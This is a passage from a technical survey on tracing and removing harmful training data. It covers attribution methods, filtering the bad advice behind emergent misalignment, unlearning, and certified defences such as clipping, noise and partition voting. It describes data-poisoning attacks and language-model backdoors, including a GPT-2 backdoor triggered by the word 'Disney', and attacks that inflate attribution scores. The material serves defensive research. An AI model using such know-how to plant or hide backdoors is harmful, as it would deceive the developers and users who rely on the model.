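The predictions put the middle two subsets in the wrong order, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Since the correlation depends only on the order, a method could overestimate every effect tenfold and still get the same score.

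Park and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes 100 to 500 trained models, and noise increases the cost. If r is the correlation that a method would achieve without training noise, λ is the noise ratio and R is the number of seeds per subset, the measured value is about

r / √(1 + λ/R).

With λ = 3.43, a method with a true correlation of 0.6 would score 0.29 with one seed and 0.46 with five. Published scores are therefore hard to compare across tasks, or across studies with different numbers of seeds. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. They reproduced the usual five-seed score equally accurately with two to five times fewer training runs.

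The correction doesn't help with interactions between examples, which the score ignores because it adds up individual contributions. Suppose a behaviour appears only when the training set includes A or B together with C or D. Four of the six pairs produce it, and the other two (A with B, and C with D) don't. The four examples play identical roles, so a reasonable method gives them equal scores and predicts the same output for every pair. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point and proposes a method that models interactions. In a test with twelve groups of training data, the method's full predictions had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the results of retraining. Reducing them to sums of individual scores lowered the correlation to 0.031.

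### DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates attribution methods on practical tasks instead of using the linear datamodeling score, partly because that score requires too much retraining for large language models. No method was best on every task, and simple alternatives were often as good or better.

One task was to select 100,000 web texts from a pool of one million for a short final stage of training. With random texts, a model with a billion parameters averaged 49.83% on seven tests. Texts selected by gradient similarity raised this to 50.26% but took 11 times as much computation. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, did equally well with almost no extra computation, and a classifier that rates how educational a text is reached 50.63%. Changing the random seed moved these averages by up to 0.1 points, so the differences between the methods are small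 but probably real.

Another task tested how well the methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. LESS, the gradient method tested on OLMo 2, averaged 0.704 with a small model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a moderation classifier, averaged 0.827. The researchers then added harmful requests paired with proper refusals, which developers often include to make models safer. LESS's score fell to 0.515 because it confused many of the refusals with unsafe examples, while WildGuard's score barely changed.

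Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on consistent falsehoods, such as answers that replaced Italy with Canada, and looked for the training examples behind each false answer. They also retrained the models without the top ten examples for each false fact. The table shows the results of both tests for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they tested.

| Method | Responsible examples found in the top 50 | False answers after removal and retraining |
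|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Dot product of gradients | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 23.0% |

Comparing activations and comparing the angle between gradients found almost the same share of the planted examples, but removing the examples each method identified had very different effects. On an older benchmark of true facts, BM25 found 86.6% of the supporting examples and LESS only 3.6%, yet the model answered fewer questions correctly after retraining without the examples LESS had chosen (29.3%, against 39.3% for BM25). A text can state a fact without the model relying on that text to answer, especially if the model had already learned the fact in pretraining.

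Recovering planted examples is still a useful test, because it requires no retraining and shows directly how many examples a method missed. But it works only when researchers know which examples are bad, and it treats them all as equally important.

The retraining results in *DATE-LM* are uncertain. They don't include a comparison with removing random examples, and the false-fact tests used only questions that the original model had answered falsely in all five rounds of testing. Some of those answers would probably have changed after any retraining. The five rounds also reduce the effect of randomness in the answers but not in training. In one toxicity test, comparing activations identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly. A model trained without any of the 70 unsafe examples gave unsafe answers 56% of the time, but removing only the 30 examples ranked highest was followed by a rise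 from 60% to 74%, most likely because of training noise.

### Removing some of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues controlled for this noise in their study of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, training 12 models for each filter, one for each combination of four sets of starting values and three orders of the data. They counted an answer as misaligned if another language model rated it below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

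Training on the full dataset made about 45% of answers misaligned, and removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked as most influential reduced misalignment to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Choosing examples by WildGuard's harmfulness ratings had less effect. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful ones raised misalignment to about 47%. Shorter training doesn't explain these results, because repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant hardly changed the results.

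A ranking that works could still produce a fall of only 5 points, because all the remaining examples are also bad advice and it doesn't take many to misalign the model. Training on a random 5% of the dataset, or 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Removing 20% leaves 4,720 examples, 16 times as many.

The differences are larger when models are trained on small parts of the ranking. The researchers divided it into ten equal parts and trained separate models on each. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Misalignment generally rose with influence in between, so the scores are informative across the whole ranking. Models trained only on low-influence examples still usually became misaligned. Part of the difference arises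 because these examples taught the narrow task less well. After training on the least influential 20%, models gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset.

The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and obviously wrong. One told a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who wanted an advanced one. However, ratings of wrongness and overconfidence predicted the effects of retraining less well than the influence scores. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

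The results also depend on which model scores the examples. For advice about cars, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for different seeds of the same model. For career and educational advice, some of the correlations between models were negative. Scores from other models could still help filter OLMo's data, but they usually worked less well than its own. An investigator who can't compute gradients for the affected model can therefore use another model's scores only as a rough guide.

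In a further experiment, half of the advice was good. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though WildGuard's top 20% contained more bad examples. With only 20% of the data removed, at least 30 of every 80 remaining examples are still bad, so it matters which bad ones the filter removes. If the developer could remove half the dataset, WildGuard's better separation would probably matter more.

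### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee also tried to remove behaviours that a model had learned from ordinary fine-tuning. They started with a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a further stage with more mathematics, code and instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 had used.

They studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with the methods from the financial-advice test, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

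Removing the identified 10% of examples was generally no better than removing random ones, except for refusal. Removing the examples chosen by a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but the retrained model had hardly learned to act as an assistant and scored low on the other behaviours too. The model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", so a 10% cut could have removed all of them. In another test, deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the number of answers in which the model used bold.

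Models trained on coding problems alone still showed most of the behaviours, although bold text and validating feelings were less common. Refusal didn't increase. Adding the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal restored the increase, which is good evidence that those documents cause it.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through many examples that each contribute so little that no small group matters. Alternatively, the model may already have one or more assistant personas from earlier training, and almost any assistant-like example makes it adopt them more consistently. If so, a coding example can make the model more likely to present both sides of a political issue because the same persona does both.

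They favour the persona explanation for most of the behaviours. Before fine-tuning, the model gave usable assistant-like answers only 14.5% of the time. Starting its reasoning with the word "Okay" made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours this closed the whole gap. Filtering also worked somewhat better from a checkpoint before mid-training, when the model had seen less assistant-like text. But diffuse teaching is a better explanation for validating feelings. For this behaviour, starting with "Okay" left a clear gap, which suggests that fine-tuning taught it, but filtering couldn't remove it.

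The experiment was small. The researchers trained only an adapter, and their model gave usable assistant-like answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version Ai2 released. They chose the behaviours by hand and don't mention repeating the runs with different seeds. They removed at most a quarter of the data in the main comparison, whereas the successful test on financial advice removed half.

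The judge may also have been looking for the wrong examples. Its instructions were to ignore each document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and reluctance to disagree, which have little to do with bold text. But the same instructions worked on the risky financial examples, so they can't explain every failure.

### Concentrated and spread-out causes

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider how many examples can produce the behaviour. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and a behaviour appears whenever at least 300 of a certain kind are present. If there are only 400 of that kind, a developer with a perfect ranking can eliminate the behaviour by removing 101 examples, about 1% of the data. If there are 5,000, the developer has to remove 4,701. If every example is of that kind, a perfect ranking is no better than a random one, and the developer has to remove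 97% of the dataset.

The cause seems to be concentrated in a few examples for refusal in Rosser and Lee's model and for harmful compliance in OLMo 2, which Xiao and Aranguri more than halved by removing a small share of the preference pairs. In the financial-advice test, the cause made up half the dataset, but the researchers removed enough data to eliminate it. The cause was widely spread in the career-advice data, where every example was bad and a few hundred were enough to produce the behaviour. The causes of most of the assistant behaviours seem even more spread out, because training on code alone produced those behaviours.

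A cause spread over many documents is also harder to find. When *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* increased the number of documents that taught each invented fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. A failed retraining test can therefore mean that the cause is spread out, the ranking is poor, or both.

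Better scores can fix part of the problem. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so it nearly vanishes once the model has learned a fact. The token that teaches the fact may then count for less than the ordinary words around it. Replacing log p with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes the 1 − p factor. The scores were tested on a separate benchmark of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. When the most documents were removed, using the log-odds increased the loss of accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC when combined with scoring only the ten most influential tokens in each document.

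Deletion may also be too weak a test of whether an example matters. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models learn to admit that a question has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. But replacing only the answers in these examples with admissions of ignorance made the models much more willing to admit ignorance than doing the same to random examples.

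The pattern was similar for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. On one test of harmful requests, the model's safety score was 0.792 before any change. Rewriting the answers to the examples that most encouraged refusal raised it to 0.880, while rewriting random examples gave 0.795. Deleting the examples that supposedly most discouraged refusal lowered it slightly to 0.784. Deletion may have had less effect because the other examples can make up for a deleted one, whereas a rewritten one pushes the model in a new direction. Luo and colleagues note that influence scores don't predict the effect of rewriting, so a successful rewrite doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour.

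Even a successful removal doesn't show that the removed examples were bad, since some backdoors depend on the clean data around them.

### Manipulated scores

All these tests assume that nobody has tried to influence the scores. Some researchers have proposed paying data providers according to attribution scores, which would give providers a reason to inflate them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a provider could raise their share of such payments to between 185% and 643% of its original level by making small changes to real data. The paper only studied providers who wanted more credit, so its results don't show how easily an attacker could hide a poisoned example. But they do mean that a high score is weak evidence that a provider's data had a large effect if the provider knows which method the investigator will use. Retraining without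 that data would show whether it did.

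## Correcting, unlearning and limiting the effect of bad data

Once an investigator has identified the bad examples, a developer can delete them and retrain the model. However, this can achieve little when many similar examples remain, as in the career-advice data, and retraining a large model is expensive. The developer can instead correct the examples or try to remove their effect from the existing model. Other methods limit in advance how much damage a few examples can do, so they also offer some protection against bad examples that nobody has found.

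### Correcting answers instead of deleting examples

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad training examples with correcting the same examples. The training set contained 6,849 questions answered with bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary conversations. Epifano picked some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or had another language model write a correct answer to the same question. The other examples and the number of training steps stayed the same. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version with three different seeds and tested each resulting model on 56 general questions.

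With the data unchanged, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The table gives the percentage after each change.

| Share of the bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

The gap at 10% could be due to chance, but the larger gaps remained with three different language models as judges. Correction also improved the model's medical knowledge. On 200 medical questions kept out of training, the model scored 12.9 points out of 100 higher after training with a quarter of the bad answers corrected than with them deleted.

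Arithmetic explains part of the difference. When every example in the one-parameter model has x = 1, training settles at the mean label. Suppose 100 good examples have y = 1 and 100 bad ones have y = −1, so the mean is 0. Deleting 25 bad examples raises it to 25/175, or 0.14. Correcting them raises it to 50/200, or 0.25, because each correction adds a good label as well as removing a bad one.

In this model, deleting 25 bad examples and adding 25 unrelated good ones would work as well as correcting 25 bad ones. Epifano tried something similar by deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of new medical questions with correct answers. This gave 23.1%, about halfway between deletion and correction. In three further runs, it again did better than deletion by about 4 points, but the results varied too much to confirm that correcting the original questions was better still.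 Some of the benefit of correction therefore comes from good medical answers in general. Rewording 10% of the bad answers without correcting them gave 29.6%, so new wording alone didn't seem to help.

Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on Google's Gemma-4-12B, and by 14.9 points when the bad data was financial advice. These results are consistent with earlier ones from Xiao and Aranguri, who swapped preference labels, and from Luo and colleagues, who rewrote answers.

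Choosing which examples to correct mattered less than correcting them. Epifano first tried to rank the data with gradient methods. The best one predicted the effects of removing ten groups of examples well (a correlation of 0.87), but it had been developed on those same groups. On 20 new random groups the correlation was −0.05, though this was a hard test because random groups differ little in how much bad advice they contain. Correcting the 685 examples that the method ranked highest also worked no better than correcting 685 bad examples chosen at random (25.1% against 24.8%). Correcting the 685 that a language-model judge rated most harmful gave 22.3%, and the judge cost only a few dollars.

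A developer can also use corrections to repair an already misaligned model. Epifano continued training the misaligned models for 107 steps. Training on corrected answers to the original questions reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. Training on ordinary conversations reduced it only to 14.9%. A developer who knows the subject of the bad data may therefore not need to find the individual examples. Epifano didn't test whether the repair survives further training, or whether misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that it did return for such prompts after other repairs.

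### Unlearning without full retraining

Approximate unlearning is meant to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain examples would have produced, using much less computation than retraining. Most of the research is about removing personal data when people request it, but developers could also use it to remove the effects of poisoned examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods. They gave each one the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. Some methods continue training on the remaining data, with or without added noise. Others do this for only the last few layers, or retrain those layers from scratch. Gradient ascent updates the model to raise its loss on the poisoned examples.

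The two models were GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews, and an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One attack reduced the image classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after unlearning, for the two extremes of poisoning. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on clean examples and disagree with it on poisoned ones.

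| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continue training on clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continue training the last layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain the whole model | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The paper's title is too strong for this attack, because continuing to train on clean data recovered at least four-fifths of the lost accuracy. But the same method generally failed against gradient matching, an attack that targets particular images. Gradient ascent had some success against gradient matching in the image classifier, but not against a GPT-2 backdoor triggered by a word such as "Disney". No method removed the effects of every attack.

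Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a harmless attack to measure how well an unlearning method has worked. They added random noise to some training images and recorded it. After unlearning, they calculated how the model's loss on each original image would change with each pixel, and compared this pattern with the recorded noise. The two should be unrelated if the model retains nothing from the altered image. The usual test, which treats a low loss as a sign that an example was in the training data, suggested that most of the methods had worked. The noise test found traces of the altered images after all of them.

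Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. First, poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. Second, poisoned examples may move the model in directions that clean data doesn't affect. The regression with two features illustrates the second reason. Its prediction was t × task + g × trigger, so the gradient for g is 2 × trigger × error. On clean examples the trigger is 0, so this gradient is 0 and training on them doesn't change g. Pawelczyk and colleagues found support for both explanations in linear models, where the mathematics is simpler than in deep networks.

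Deep networks don't separate features so neatly, and the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' language models did fade with clean training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also reports mixed results. For example, clean fine-tuning completely removed backdoors triggered by headlines about future events, but other backdoors survived it.

Other researchers' tests of unlearning also gave conflicting results about which attacks are hardest to undo. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that unlearning could reduce the damage from flipped labels but that no method removed it completely. In *MUBox* (2025), which used the same type of image classifier as Pawelczyk and colleagues, most methods neutralised a backdoor but several failed on flipped labels.

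Outside an experiment, the investigator is unlikely to have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Even full retraining can then fail, because the poisoned examples left in the data may be enough to recreate the backdoor.

### Clipping and noise

A developer can limit the effect of unidentified examples by clipping, which shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a chosen maximum, C. After clipping, neither the clean mean g nor the added example's gradient g_v can be longer than C, so they differ by at most 2C. By the identity for one added example,

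change in mean gradient ≤ 2C/(n + 1).

In the ten-example case, w was 1 and the added example had a gradient of 180, which sent w to −0.8 in one step. Clipping at C = 1 reduces that gradient to 1. The mean gradient is then 0.1, and with a learning rate of 0.1,

w′ = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

As training continues, the clean examples pull w back towards 1, and it settles at about 0.94 instead of 0.

The protection weakens as the number of bad examples grows. With nine copies of the bad example and the nine clean ones, w settles at 0.5. With a tenth copy, the bad examples outnumber the clean ones and w falls just below zero.

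A backdoor can succeed with far fewer poisoned examples, because clean data may not counteract them at all. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples contain a trigger. With C = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, they can change the trigger's weight by up to 0.001 per step, or up to 1 over 1,000 steps. Clipping also does little against attacks such as gradient matching, which depend on the direction of the gradients rather than on unusual length.

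Clipping has drawbacks even when all the data is clean. At w = 0, each of the nine clean examples has a gradient of −2, so clipping at 1 halves the first step. Rare but correct examples may also have large gradients, and clipping then makes the model learn less from them.

Adding random noise to the clipped gradients gives a guarantee about the finished model. With C = 1, the shift in the ten-example case is at most 0.2, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 keeps d, the ratio of shift to noise, at or below 0.5. Without clipping, the noise needed a standard deviation of 36 to achieve this.

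Suppose training on clean data produces a model with a particular error in 1% of runs. If d is 0.5, one added example can raise this rate to at most 3.4%. d grows in proportion to the number of added examples, so with ten it can reach 5, and the guarantee then allows the error in up to 99.6% of runs. Dong and colleagues prove that d also grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 steps at 0.5 each also give a d of 5.

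Noise reduces accuracy because training has to add it to every parameter. With batches of 1,000 and C = 1, keeping d at 0.5 for one step requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 per parameter. Across a million parameters, this noise has a total length of about 4, while the mean gradient can't be longer than 1. Larger batches reduce the problem. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also warns that private training can introduce harmful biases, such as discrimination. Noise has a different use in unlearning, where adding it reduced GPT-2's accuracy by 10% in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests.

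### Training many models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a deterministic guarantee. They split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and return the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing an example changes one part and at most one vote.

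Suppose 50 models classify an image of a bag. Thirty vote "safe", 13 vote "dangerous" and 7 vote for other classes. Each vote an attacker switches from "safe" to "dangerous" cuts the 17-vote lead by two. After eight switches the count is 22 to 21 and the answer is still "safe", but a ninth would reverse it. Adding or removing up to eight examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

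More parts allow more votes, but each model has less data and makes more mistakes. The last column of the table shows how many examples can be added or removed with half of the test images still certain to get the correct label.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
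| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a vote among 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, can withstand hundreds of bad examples. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only nine changes and lowers accuracy a great deal, whereas the main gradient-matching experiments altered 500 images. The guarantee is much stronger against attackers who can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi certified CIFAR-10 against 392 flipped labels at 89.0% accuracy.

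*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can do much better than voting. If its conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided that the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

Text is harder to certify because a language model chooses each token partly from the tokens before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. There are also many harmless ways to phrase an answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. If the votes above were for the next token, nine changes could replace the winner with the runner-up, but a harmful token with no votes would need at least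 15 changes to tie with the winner.

They certified the validity of an agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data, and the stability of up to eight tokens after preference training. In tests with actual backdoors, voting also reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main obstacle is the time needed to generate text with many models.

These guarantees cover fine-tuning and preference data. Extending them to pretraining would be far harder because the number of certified changes cannot exceed half the number of models. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, a developer would need to pretrain at least 500 separate models and have all of them vote on every token. Splitting Souly and colleagues' largest dataset among 500 models would give each about 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the study's smallest dataset.

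### Bounding every parameter that training could reach

Sosnin and colleagues' method, Abstract Gradient Training, analyses one model instead of many. For each parameter, it keeps a range that contains every value training could have reached if an attacker had changed up to a chosen number of examples. Each range starts with zero width. At each step, the method calculates the most extreme possible gradients within the current ranges, assumes the worst choice of bad examples, and widens the ranges to match. If the finished model gives the same answer for every combination of values in the ranges, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.

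Suppose the one-parameter model is at w = 1 with ten clean examples, and an attacker can replace one of them with anything. Without clipping, the replacement could have any gradient, so w could take any value after one step. Clipping at 1 limits the mean gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1, which keeps w between 0.99 and 1.01.

At the next step, the method combines the lowest w with the highest gradient, although that gradient occurs only at the highest w. The calculated range is therefore 0.978 to 1.022, while the true range is 0.982 to 1.018. The error compounds, and after ten steps the calculated range extends 0.24 either side of 1, although no attacker could have moved w by more than 0.05.

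Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. They also treated the whole training run as one optimisation problem, which tracks how the values depend on one another. For a model with 10 parameters and 128 training examples, one of which the attacker could relabel, the faster method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. The exact method reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

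The faster method can handle larger networks. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the final layer of a small image classifier on retinal scans, in batches of 6,000. They could guarantee that fine-tuning would improve its accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch were wrong. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, voting always gave stronger guarantees, but training its 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

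The guarantees hold only if the attacker can't change the order of the data, the starting parameters or the training settings, so they don't cover attacks on data ordering. They also compare the model only with one trained on the original data. If that data already contains bad medical advice, a certificate can show that the resulting behaviour is stable, but not that it is safe.

Larger networks generally have weaker guarantees, because errors in the ranges build up across more parameters. The one experiment with a language model used GPT-2 only to turn film reviews into lists of numbers, and the analysis covered the training of a separate network with 100 hidden neurons. No one has computed useful bounds of this kind for the full training of a large language model.
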